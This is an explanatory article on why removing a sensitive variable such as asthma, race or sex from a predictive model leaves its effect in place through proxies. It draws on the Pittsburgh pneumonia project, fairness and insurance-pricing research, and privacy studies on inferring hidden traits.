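# Why deleting a sensitive variable from a model does not remove its effect, and what to do instead

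## What happened when a pneumonia model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death?

A predictive model is a formula or program that uses known facts about a new case to estimate something unknown. A computer builds it from records of past cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are likely to die, and banks use them to estimate which borrowers will repay. Often one of the recorded facts should not influence the estimate, such as a diagnosis or a person's race or sex. Such a fact is called a sensitive variable. The simplest way to stop a model from using it is deletion, which means training and running the model without it. Deletion is easy to do and to explain, but it often leaves much of the variable's effect in place because other facts about the person carry some of the same information.

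A well-known case comes from American hospitals in the 1990s, where the sensitive variable was asthma.

### A project to treat low-risk patients at home

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center set out to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the group as a collaboration between pneumonia researchers and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. A large part of the motive was to save money. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports more than 900,000 US hospital admissions for pneumonia in 1987 and health-care costs above $3 billion.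 It adds that patients with mild cases would usually be more comfortable at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) uses estimates that a hospital case cost about $7,517 in 1994 and a home-treated case at most $421.

The larger of the project's two datasets covered 14,199 adult inpatients with pneumonia at 78 US hospitals. It gave 46 facts about each patient's condition around admission, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. Each fact is an input, like a column in a table with one row per patient. Another column held the outcome, whether the patient died in hospital. About 11 percent did.

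To train a model, a computer adjusts the numbers inside it until its output fits the known outcomes as closely as possible. Researchers say a model has "learned" something when training has left a pattern in those numbers. The Pittsburgh group trained its models on 9,847 of the patients and kept back the other 4,352 to test the models on people who weren't used in training. For a new patient, the model uses the inputs to predict the probability of death.

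The group compared eight methods on this dataset, three of which matter for the asthma story. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so anyone can check whether the weight on asthma raises or lowers the prediction. Rule learning produces statements in words. One published rule predicts low risk for a patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level. A neural network passes the inputs through a layer of intermediate sums. The one in the 1997 study had roughly 600 weights and took about 24 hours to train on a workstation, and a doctor would have learned very little about its predictions from reading the weights.

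The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Caruana, Lou and colleagues later reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the neural net had reached 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

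That gap probably overstates the neural net's advantage. The two figures match the 0.863 and 0.774 that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 for the project's smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, where the outcome included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 on that dataset with half the training data, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing its variables had hurt the final version. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the neural net's score. On the larger dataset, the neural net led logistic regression by only about 0.02. Still, it was the project's most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial.

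### The asthma rule

Richard Ambrosino was training the rule-based model one night when he noticed a strange rule in its output: patients with a history of asthma are at low risk and should be treated as outpatients. He showed it to Rich Caruana, the graduate student who had trained the neural net, and they took it to the project's next meeting, which doctors attended (Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem*, 2020).

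The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) gives their explanation in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing, notice trouble early and get to a doctor sooner. Doctors then treat them as high-risk patients, admit them immediately and may send them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana said on a Microsoft Research podcast (2018) that the asthmatics had "almost half the chance of dying".

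The doctors' explanation was an informed guess. The data could not confirm it because the 46 inputs described the patient's condition around admission but not the treatment that followed. Every patient in the larger dataset was in hospital, so admission alone cannot explain why those with asthma did better. The difference would have to come from how quickly and intensively they were treated. A model with only these inputs cannot distinguish a harmless illness from one that brings better care.

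### True in the data and dangerous in use

The pattern was a correct forecast of what happens to asthmatics who get the care asthmatics normally get. As Caruana points out, an insurance company needs this forecast to decide how much money to set aside for next year's claims. A model that took account of asthma would serve the insurer better than one that did not, because the insurer does not change how patients are treated.

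If a hospital used the same forecast to decide whom to admit, it would send asthmatics home because past asthmatic patients had done well. Those patients did well because they were admitted, so the hospital would be withholding the treatment that had lowered their risk.

Cooper and colleagues had described the assumption that makes this error possible in 1997. Using inpatient records to decide who can be treated at home requires assuming that patients who are very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. For asthmatics, this assumption is false if the doctors were right. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be a clean test, but the researchers ruled it out as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home and do worse there.

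The test patients would not have exposed the problem either. They came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care, so a model scored better on the test if it gave asthmatics a low risk. Caruana later told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has picked up half a dozen patterns that are statistically true but wrong for the model's purpose. That is a strong claim, but the mechanism is common, because doctors treat the patients they worry about and the records contain the outcomes after treatment.

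Researchers could correct the asthma pattern in the models they could read. They could delete the rule from the rule-based system, and in the logistic regression they could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. The neural net had almost certainly learned the pattern too, and Caruana thought he could find a way to fix it, but he worried about what else the net might have learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest, for example, that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the net might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the researchers had found no rule that would alert them to it. The group therefore went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, and set aside the more accurate neural net.

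The worry now looks justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a modern, readable model on the larger dataset, and it predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and get more of it.

### The obvious repair

When a model learns that asthma lowers the risk of death, the first fix most people think of is to remove the asthma column from the data and retrain the model. Caruana and colleagues listed this in 2015 as one of three ways to repair the neural net. The other two were to retrain without any asthmatics in the data, and to relabel the asthmatics as if they had died, so that the outcome column would reflect how much care they had needed. The researchers noted that relabelling would mix up care with death, but they expressed no doubt about dropping the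 column.

Two years later Caruana wrote that removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease cannot solve the problem. He recommended keeping them in the data and using a model that people can read and edit. Editing means changing what a trained model does with a variable, rather than withholding the variable from training. By 2022 he was giving this advice more forcefully in his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*: "Must keep potentially offending features in model!" He advised letting the model become as biased as it can, then deleting or editing its parts after seeing what it learned.

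The change is smaller than it may seem, since Caruana and colleagues already preferred to edit their own readable model in 2015, and the list concerned a neural net that nobody could edit by hand. But deletion was on that list as a repair, and from 2017 on the position is that it does not work. The later advice is to start by giving the model the variable whose influence is to be removed, which runs against common sense. Without an asthma column, however, training can attach much of the same effect to other inputs that asthmatics tend to share, where it is harder to find. Should someone who wants to remove the influence withhold the variable, or include it and then edit the model? And what can they do if the model is too complicated to edit?

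### Four things that "removing a variable" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that people use the same phrase for operations with quite different results.

One option is deletion in the strict sense, which means removing the asthma column. The asthmatics and their unusually good outcomes stay in the training data. Deletion does guarantee that two patients who are alike in all the remaining inputs get the same prediction, whether or not one of them has asthma.

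Another approach is to remove the people, as in the proposal to retrain without asthmatics, so that their good outcomes don't affect the model. The model then gives an asthmatic the same risk as a non-asthmatic with the same findings. That is safer than a falsely low number, but it still leaves out the extra risk that the doctors see in asthma. The method also discards data, and it makes little sense for an attribute like sex, because a lender who left all women out of the training data would have a model based only on men.

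A third meaning is that the model's predictions should not depend on asthma at all, either through its own column or through a proxy, which is an input or combination of inputs that stands in for it. Checking that asthma is missing from the list of inputs is not enough to establish this, because it depends on how the model behaves.

Finally, some people want asthmatics and non-asthmatics to get the same predicted risk on average. When the model's output is a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, the equivalent goal is equal rates of favourable decisions, which researchers call demographic parity. A model that makes no use of asthma can still fail this standard, for instance if a hospital's asthmatics are younger than its other patients. It would also be the wrong standard in the pneumonia case, because the doctors believed that asthmatics without prompt care are in more danger than other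 patients. They wanted the model to predict a higher risk for asthmatics, whereas the data showed a lower one.

### The same question about race and sex

Lenders, employers and insurers face the same choice with race, sex and other attributes, though often for a different reason. The asthma pattern misleads because using it to decide treatment would change the care that produced it, whereas a bank may have to disregard an applicant's race even if race would improve its forecasts, because law or ethics forbids using it. The technical task is much the same, and Caruana names race and gender alongside asthma and heart disease as variables to keep and edit. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt's slides for the talk *Fairness through Awareness* also list medical minorities with ethnic and religious ones, and health care with banking, insurance and education.

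Discrimination researchers doubted that deletion was enough well before 2015. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that a computer extracts from a database to help decide who gets credit or benefits. They showed that removing all the discriminatory attributes is not enough when other background knowledge is available. One example is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A rule that rejects everyone from a certain postcode doesn't mention race, but combined with the knowledge that nearly everyone there belongs to one ethnic group, it amounts to a refusal of that group. Pedreschi and colleagues formally connected discriminatory rules to apparently safe ones in this way, and tested the approach on a dataset of German credit records. In the later journal version, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini note that anti-discrimination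 laws also cover housing, personnel selection and wages.

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and three co-authors reject "fairness through blindness", the idea of ignoring protected attributes such as sex or race. Later writers mostly call it "fairness through unawareness". Dwork and her co-authors object that the remaining inputs can hold enough information to reconstruct the deleted attribute, a problem known as redundant encoding. They had online advertising in mind, where a company may base its decisions on months or years of a person's activity. They wrote that deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a user is gay. By their account, such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody intends or recognises it.

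## Why does the effect survive when the variable is deleted?

Without the asthma column, training assigns part of asthmatics' low risk to the remaining inputs that are more common among them. Simple algebra gives the size of that part.

### One remaining input

Take an outcome y, a sensitive variable d and a single remaining input x, and suppose that

y = a + bx + cd + noise.

Here b is the change in y when x rises by one unit and d stays fixed, and c is the direct effect of d, the change in y when only d changes. The noise is everything else that affects y, and it is unrelated to x and d. With enough data, a linear regression of y on x and d recovers b and c.

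Without the d column, the regression has to fit a straight line to x alone. The line with the smallest squared errors has the slope Cov(x,y)/Var(x). The variance, Var(x), measures how much x differs from person to person, and the covariance, Cov(x,y), measures how far x and y move together. Putting the first equation in place of y gives Cov(x,y) = b·Var(x) + c·Cov(x,d), so the slope on x becomes

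b + c · Cov(x,d)/Var(x).

The fraction is the average change in d that goes with one unit of x. The coefficient on x now contains the effect of x plus a portion of the effect of d. Econometricians call the extra portion omitted-variable bias, because the coefficient no longer measures the effect of x by itself. But this line is still the best available forecast from x alone, so collecting more data does not remove the extra portion.

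The extra portion can also lower a coefficient. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) gives a toy dataset of eight college applicants, four of them from a protected group. That group has higher SAT scores, but the college rejects one of its members and admits an identical applicant from the other group. A linear regression that includes the group column adds 52 percentage points to the predicted chance of admission for every 100 SAT points. Without that column, it adds only 24. A high score now also indicates that an applicant is more likely to belong to the protected group, which the college treats worse, so the model gives less weight to SAT scores, where that group has the advantage.

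### Any kind of model

Neural networks and other flexible models do not have one slope per input, but the same thing happens in them. With enough data, a model trained without d approaches the average outcome among people who share the same remaining inputs. Statisticians write this average as E[y|x]. If d is either 1 (asthma) or 0 (no asthma), then

E[y|x] = P(d=1|x) · E[y|x,d=1] + P(d=0|x) · E[y|x,d=0].

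Here P(d=1|x) is the share of asthmatics among all patients with inputs x, and E[y|x,d=1] is the average outcome of those asthmatics. The prediction equals an average of the asthmatic and non-asthmatic predictions, weighted by how likely the patient is to have asthma given the remaining inputs.

This identity holds whatever the training method. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses it to explain how an insurance price calculated without a protected characteristic can still depend on that characteristic. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same researchers, points out that the inference is implicit in the definition of such a price. Nobody has to program it, and the model doesn't need to contain an explicit estimate of who has asthma. The effect survives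 because the weights P(d|x) differ from person to person. Averaging out, a remedy that needs d during training, replaces them with the same weights for everyone.

### The arithmetic for 10,000 patients

Imagine 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma. Doctors have prescribed an inhaler to 900 of the asthmatics and to 450 of the other 9,000 patients. The risk of death is 6% with asthma and 12% without, whether or not the patient has a prescription. A model that sees both columns predicts exactly these two figures. A model that sees only the prescription can do no better than the death rate in each row of this table:

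| | Asthma | No asthma | All patients | Deaths | Predicted risk without the asthma column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 54 + 54 = 108 | 8.0% |
| No prescription | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 | 6 + 1,026 = 1,032 | 11.9% |

Two thirds of the patients with a prescription have asthma, so their predicted risk is 8%, two thirds of the way from 12% down to 6%. Only about 1 in 87 patients without a prescription has asthma, so their predicted risk stays close to 12%.

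The average prediction for asthmatics is now 8.4%, because 900 of them get 8.0% and 100 get 11.9%. For the other patients it is 11.7%. Deleting the variable reduced the gap between the groups from 6 points to 3.3. More than half of the gap remains, even though asthma no longer has any direct effect on the prediction.

Deleting the variable also creates a new error. The 450 non-asthmatics with a prescription have a 12% risk of death, but the model predicts 8.0%. A hospital that sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk would send these people home too, although they don't have the asthma that produced the low figure. An ordinary check of the predictions would not reveal this error, because about 80 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 8.0% do die.

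### How much of the effect survives

The surviving share in this example is 3.3/6, or 56%. It equals the R-squared from predicting the sensitive variable, d, with the remaining inputs, which is the proportion of the variation in d that those inputs account for. R-squared is 0 if the inputs carry no information about d and 1 if they determine it completely.

To see why the two numbers agree, we can write p for P(d=1|x), the chance that a patient has asthma given the remaining inputs. In the example, the outcome depends on those inputs only through d, so the model predicts 12 − 6p. The gap between the groups' average predictions is therefore 6 points times the difference in their average p. That average is 0.601 for asthmatics and 0.044 for everyone else, a difference of 0.557.

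This difference is always an R-squared. Let π be the share of people with d = 1. Among people with the same inputs, a fraction p have d = 1, so the average p in that group is E[p²]/π. In the other group it is (π − E[p²])/(1 − π). Subtracting one from the other gives

(E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(p)/Var(d),

which is the R-squared of predicting d by p. The difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities also has a life of its own in statistics. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics courses, describes it as a measure of fit that Tjur proposed in 2009.

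If the remaining inputs also affect the outcome themselves, the total gap between groups includes their effects too. For example, if the asthmatics were younger, the gap would include the effect of age. The part of the gap that comes from d still shrinks to R-squared times its original size, as long as the effect of d is the same size for everyone.

Ghili and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which classifies people by a weighted sum of their inputs, on three public datasets. They compared the rates at which two groups received the positive classification, with and without the sensitive variable. On US census data, where the model predicted high income, deletion reduced the gap between men and women only from 17.0 to 16.3 percentage points. On German credit records, where the sensitive variable was age, the gap fell from 26 to 23 points. On the COMPAS dataset of criminal records,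 the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 35 to 22 points. Part of the remaining gap may be the inputs' own effect, so these figures do not measure R-squared, but they show that the benefit of deletion varies widely between datasets.

A direct way to estimate R-squared is to train a second model that predicts the sensitive variable from the remaining inputs. *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* (Mervič, 2023) demonstrates this kind of check on the census data, but it measures accuracy, which can mislead when the trait is uncommon. In the inhaler example, predicting that nobody has asthma is correct for 90% of patients, even though the prediction uses no information about them and has an R-squared of zero.

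Redundant encoding is strongest when R-squared equals 1. Every p is then 0 or 1, so the remaining inputs x fully reconstruct the sensitive variable d, and E[y|x] equals E[y|x,d]. A model with enough data and flexibility therefore gives everyone the same prediction before and after d is deleted.

### Many weak clues

An inhaler prescription is an unusually strong clue to asthma. Most inputs are much weaker, but a model can add them up. Suppose that some yes-or-no fact is true of 60% of asthmatics and 40% of other patients. Its correlation with asthma is only about 0.12, and used alone it would let 1.5% of the effect survive. Now suppose the records contain many such facts, and that they are unrelated to one another within each group. A linear regression on k of them has

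R² = 0.015k / (1 + 0.015k).

With ten facts, 13% of the effect survives, rising to 60% with 100 facts and 94% with 1,000. The share rises because the small differences between the groups all point the same way and add up, while the random variation in individual facts partly cancels out. Real inputs overlap, so the share rises more slowly and can level off well below 100%. For example, ten columns that all reflect income reveal little more than one of them does.

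*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) lists postal codes, employment history and spending patterns as frequent proxies for race in credit scoring. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes single inputs that reveal a protected attribute, such as the name on a résumé, from combinations of inputs that reveal it together, such as a person's browsing history.

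Some models can infer group membership from inputs that are each uncorrelated with it. Suppose half the population answers yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers are independent, and a person belongs to a certain group exactly when their two answers differ. Half of the people who answer yes to either question are members, and so are half of those who answer no, so each answer alone is uncorrelated with membership. Together, the two answers determine it. A linear regression on the two answers cannot use this pattern because it only adds up their separate effects. A decision tree can, since it splits people by one answer and then splits each half by the other, and so can a neural network.

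Checking the columns one at a time for suspicious correlations would find nothing here. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a definition that covers such cases. One variable is a proxy for another if, in some context set by the values of other variables, knowing the first allows someone to infer the second. In the example, the answer to one question is a proxy for membership once the other answer is known. The definition in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) is not limited to single columns either. It applies to components of a model's behaviour that closely track the protected attribute and influence the output.

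### Why not delete the proxies too?

Deleting the inhaler column as well reduces the effect, but usually by less than the size of the column's coefficient suggests. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* describes removing such proxies as a popular approach and says that policymakers may come to expect it.

Suppose the imaginary records also show whether a doctor has ever noted wheezing, which is true of 800 asthmatics and 900 other patients. Within each group, wheezing and prescriptions are unrelated. A linear regression with both columns, but without asthma, lowers the predicted risk by 3.3 points for a prescription and by 1.4 points for wheezing, and 63% of the asthma gap survives. If someone deletes the prescription column and retrains the model, the reduction for wheezing nearly doubles, to 2.7 points, and the surviving share of the gap falls to 31%. Deleting the most obvious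 proxy has removed half of the remaining effect, and the rest remains through wheezing. Deleting the wheezing column too would shift weight to the next correlate, perhaps an allergy or the name of the patient's clinic.

Each step also throws away information that nobody objects to. In the algebra for one input, removing x eliminates the unwanted part of its coefficient but also b, the effect of x itself. The invented prescriptions had no effect of their own, but a real inhaler prescription might point to chronic lung disease, which a doctor would want the model to take into account. In their discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues consider the extreme case of keeping only the inputs that are independent of the sensitive variable, and observe that this may discard a large part of the legitimate information. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope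 and Sydnor (2011) propose a method that eliminates proxy effects without the loss of accuracy from banning contentious variables outright.

### When deletion works

The formula for E[y|x] identifies two situations in which deletion is enough.

The sensitive variable may be independent of the remaining inputs, in which case P(d|x) is the same for everybody and the inputs don't reveal who has the trait. If asthmatics and other patients were equally likely to have an inhaler, the model without the asthma column would predict the overall death rate, 11.4%, for all 10,000 patients. The independence has to hold for all the inputs jointly. The two questions whose answers differ only for group members are each independent of group membership, but together they reveal it.

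Or the sensitive variable may have no effect on the outcome once the remaining inputs are known. The formula then averages two equal numbers, so the weights make no difference. Lindholm and colleagues construct an insurance portfolio in which a protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.9 with one permitted input and 0.1 with another, and the expected claim depends only on the second input. Deleting the protected characteristic changes no price, despite the 0.9 correlation, because it adds nothing to the prediction once the second input is known. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states the general result that if the outcome is independent of the sensitive variable given the remaining inputs, the price without that variable equals the price that averages it out.

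The price in the constructed portfolio still fails demographic parity, because it varies with an input that is slightly correlated with the protected characteristic. Lindholm and colleagues think enforcing parity here would be a mistake. It would forbid one insurer from using an input that another may use, merely because their customers differ.

Deletion also nearly works when either the correlation or the effect is small. But checking this requires records of the sensitive variable, so an organisation that has never collected them cannot tell whether either is small.

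### Will a model always find a stand-in?

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, call proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" whenever the law forbids the use of a "directly predictive" trait, meaning one whose predictive power the permitted data cannot capture more directly. Training picks up correlations between inputs and outcomes, whatever their cause. If the trait predicts the outcome, inputs that correlate with the trait will usually predict the outcome too, and a model without the trait will rely on those inputs. If the obvious ones are banned, the model will rely on less obvious ones, and more data will supply better ones.

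Prince and Schwarcz give as one example the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from using genetic test results and some obvious substitutes, such as family medical history. They argue that a model could instead use membership of a genetics community on social media. They also suggest that a combination of location, web-browsing and shopping data might identify people with harmful variants of the BRCA genes, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

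Their definition of proxy discrimination requires more than a correlation. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to BRCA testing. If the insurer added genetic test results to the model, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership must have been a proxy for genes. If it added race instead, membership would predict claims as well as before, assuming that factors such as income and access to health care explain any racial difference in life expectancy. Membership would then not be a proxy for race, even though Black applicants would be more likely to pay the higher price. Adding the variable reverses omitted-variable bias, because putting d back into the regression removes the part of the coefficient that came from d and leaves b.

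The argument is sound if its premises hold, but they hold more fully in some cases than in others. Whether a trait is directly predictive depends partly on what else is in the data. Prince and Schwarcz's clearest case is the gene for Huntington's disease, which causes the illness so reliably that no other information makes it redundant. Sex is a weaker case. It predicts car insurance claims because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men and insurers find care hard to measure. Devices that record sudden stops are beginning to measure it, so stand-ins for sex should become less useful for predicting claims as the devices spread. In another of their examples, a job calls for tall people but the data do not include height. A model may then favour men based on their viewing habits, and would stop if it had the applicants' heights.

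The missing variable in the height example is legitimate. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives the same effect for models that evaluate applicants. If the data leave out a relevant quality that is more common among women, such as public service experience, other features that correlate with gender become proxies for that quality. This can happen even when the outcomes used for training are unbiased.

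So more data makes the sensitive variable easier to reconstruct, which raises R-squared, but it can also provide better measures of the real causes, which lowers c. Prince and Schwarcz accept this for cases like height, where they expect discrimination to decline as data improve. Their word "inevitable" best fits traits like the Huntington's gene. Most traits combine both cases. Sex, for example, predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through smoking and other measurable habits, and partly through social roles that are hard to quantify.

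Their statement that models "seek out" proxies is figurative, because training does not look for the sensitive variable. An input gets weight only if the training data show a link between it and the outcome, and for a rare trait there may be too few cases to separate that link from chance. An insurer with a few thousand customers probably has too few people with the Huntington's gene for its model to learn that visits to a support group's website predict claims. The share of the effect that survives can then be smaller than the R-squared that unlimited data would allow.

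A deleted variable's effect survives only if the remaining data contain stand-ins for it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make this point in *Private Again* about AI agents that could shop for people without revealing who they are. A retailer that sees only an anonymous agent cannot infer the buyer's race or sex. They add that a shipping address, payment data or a device's technical fingerprint could make that inference possible again.

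Prince and Schwarcz argue mainly from how training works and from hypothetical cases. They concede that it is immensely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to say in advance how likely a particular model is to discriminate by proxy. For example, American insurers use credit information, which predicts claims. Critics regard it as a proxy for income and race, since people with low incomes tend to have lower credit scores. But Prince and Schwarcz report that much of the available evidence favours the explanation that credit information predicts claims because it reflects how careful policyholders are. To settle the question for a given model, an analyst has to add the sensitive variable and see how much the weight on credit information changes.

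## How much do the remaining inputs reveal?

The better the remaining inputs predict a deleted variable, the more of its effect can survive. Researchers measure how well they predict it by training a second model to predict the sensitive variable from the remaining inputs, then testing that model on people who were not in the training data.

The score is meaningful only relative to a baseline, which is the share of people in the larger group for accuracy and 0.5 for the AUC, whatever the size of the groups. The fixed baseline makes the AUC convenient for comparing studies, but an AUC does not translate directly into R-squared, which measures the surviving share of the effect. If the second model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to an R-squared of about 17% when half the people have the trait, but only about 5% when one person in twenty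 has it.

### Diagnoses in Facebook posts

*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) compared the medical records of 999 patients with their Facebook posts, which contained about 20 million words. The patients had agreed to share both. The researchers described each patient's language with 500 numbers for the use of particular words and word pairs, and 200 for the use of topics, which a program had formed by grouping words that often occur together. A model made of many randomised decision trees then predicted 21 categories of diagnosis from these numbers.

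The model predicted all 21 conditions better than chance. The AUC was 0.79 for pregnancy (among women only), 0.74 for diabetes, 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses. Body-mass index, a standard risk factor, predicted diabetes in the same patients with an AUC of 0.64.

Posts also reveal a person's age, sex and race, which predict many illnesses by themselves, so Merchant and colleagues used those three facts as a second, stricter baseline. Adding the posts improved predictions for 18 of the 21 categories. For 10 categories, the posts alone predicted better than age, sex and race together.

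Some of the clues are obvious, such as "drunk" and "bottle" for alcohol abuse, but others are not. The quarter of patients who wrote most about God, family and prayer were 15 times as likely to have diabetes as the quarter who wrote least about them. Only 49 patients had diabetes, so that figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to infinity. All the patients came from one urban health system, so the link may not exist elsewhere.

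### Diagnoses that someone has removed from the record

Medical records contain stronger clues than Facebook posts do, because a diagnosis leads to tests and treatment. Hospitals that share records sometimes hide diagnoses such as HIV infection or drug addiction, and privacy researchers have studied how well this works.

*Understanding the Challenges with Medical Data Segmentation for Privacy* (Chan, Lam and Mitchell, 2013) describes an early attempt to infer a condition from other findings. Its program searches medical literature, not patient data, for conditions that fit a combination of findings. Given rotavirus infection, weight loss, toxoplasmosis and cervical cancer, it returned AIDS. Medical experts who saw only those four findings reached the same conclusion. None of the four is strong evidence of AIDS by itself. Toxoplasmosis, for example, is a parasitic infection that affects perhaps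 a third of the world's population. The example shows that such an inference is possible, but not how often it would be right.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Are My EHRs Private Enough?*, tested the idea on patients of two hospitals near Chicago. They chose 13 sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression, drug dependence and infertility, and predicted each from laboratory results, medications and procedures. They used a logistic regression, which had several thousand yes-or-no inputs for most of the diagnoses, and trained it on only a tenth of the patients to imitate an attacker with few labelled cases.

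Mao and colleagues then deleted the inputs most closely associated with each diagnosis, in steps up to the top 1,000, and retrained the model after each step. For five diagnoses, the AUC fell below 0.6 before they had deleted 400 inputs. For seven others, it fell below 0.7 after between 200 and 700 deletions. For the last one, it was still above 0.7 after 1,000. They consider this encouraging, because 12 of the 13 diagnoses became hard to identify. But this required deleting hundreds of medical facts per diagnosis, and an AUC just under 0.7 is still higher than the AUC for predicting depression from Facebook posts. An attacker with more data or a more flexible model would probably do better.

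The researchers also ran a simulation, and its results agreed with the algebra of weak clues. They filled a table with random yes-or-no inputs and let how often each input was "yes" differ between patients with and without the diagnosis. The model identified the patients with the diagnosis perfectly. When the frequencies were the same in both groups, it could not identify them at all.

Bonomi, Gousheh and Fan (2023), in *Enabling Health Data Sharing with Fine-Grained Privacy*, tested how accurately an attacker could guess hidden diagnoses in the worst case. In a public set of intensive-care records, they hid 45 diagnosis codes for drug abuse, alcohol abuse, HIV and sickle cell anemia. US law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to get a patient's permission before sharing information about these conditions. The simulated attacker knew from other patients how often one diagnosis follows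 another, and guessed the hidden codes from the visible ones. For the most exposed code, more than 80% of the guesses were right in one experiment and 100% in a second experiment with the same codes. These are maxima, so a typical code was safer. A special symbol also showed the attacker where each code was missing, an advantage that deletion would remove.

Some database owners already remove more than the diagnosis. *ECG-ViEW II, a freely accessible electrocardiogram database* reports removing 215,725 stigmatised diagnoses, along with drugs that could reveal a patient's condition, especially HIV antivirals. *Effective Privacy Protection Strategies for Pregnancy and Gestation Information* finds that hiding fixed fields in Chinese hospital records does not conceal pregnancies, because hormone tests and delivery procedures appear elsewhere in the record.

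### Race in X-rays and clinical notes

The inputs can reveal a trait even when no human expert can see it in them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists do not normally expect to show race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers tested some likely explanations, but body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diseases with 0.61.

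Lotter (2024) offers a partial explanation in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. He reports that technical settings for taking and processing the images affect the race predictions, and that this partly reflects biases in how the datasets were created. If so, some of the signal comes from hospital routines rather than patients' bodies and may not carry over to another hospital, but a model trained on those images can still use it.

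*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar test on clinical notes with explicit indicators of race removed. Models could still identify the patients' self-reported race, but human experts who read the same notes could not do so accurately.

### Likes, surnames and addresses

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used Facebook likes to predict the private traits of more than 58,000 volunteers. The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing Black from white Americans, 0.88 for gay from straight men, and 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model had to rely mostly on likes with no obvious connection to the trait.

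US lenders rarely have applicants' race on record, so they estimate it to check their own decisions for discrimination. They often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a surname and an address (Sharma, 2026, *Now You See Me Now You Don't*). Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a certain group, which is odds of 2 to 3. If members of the group are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 8 to 3, a probability of about 73%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

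### How strong the proxies are in common test data

Fairness researchers try out their methods on a small number of public datasets, and these differ greatly in how much they reveal. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures eight cases in the same way:

| Data | Sensitive variable | Share of the larger group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 54% | 0.998 |
| US census records | Married or not | 52% | 0.99 |
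| US crime statistics | Ethnicity | 58% | 0.98 |
| US census records | Sex | 68% | 0.93 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Skin tone | 86% | 0.89 |
| German credit records | Age over 25 or not | 81% | 0.79 |
| COMPAS criminal records | Ethnicity | 60% | 0.69 |
| Newer US census survey | Ethnicity | 89% | 0.68 |

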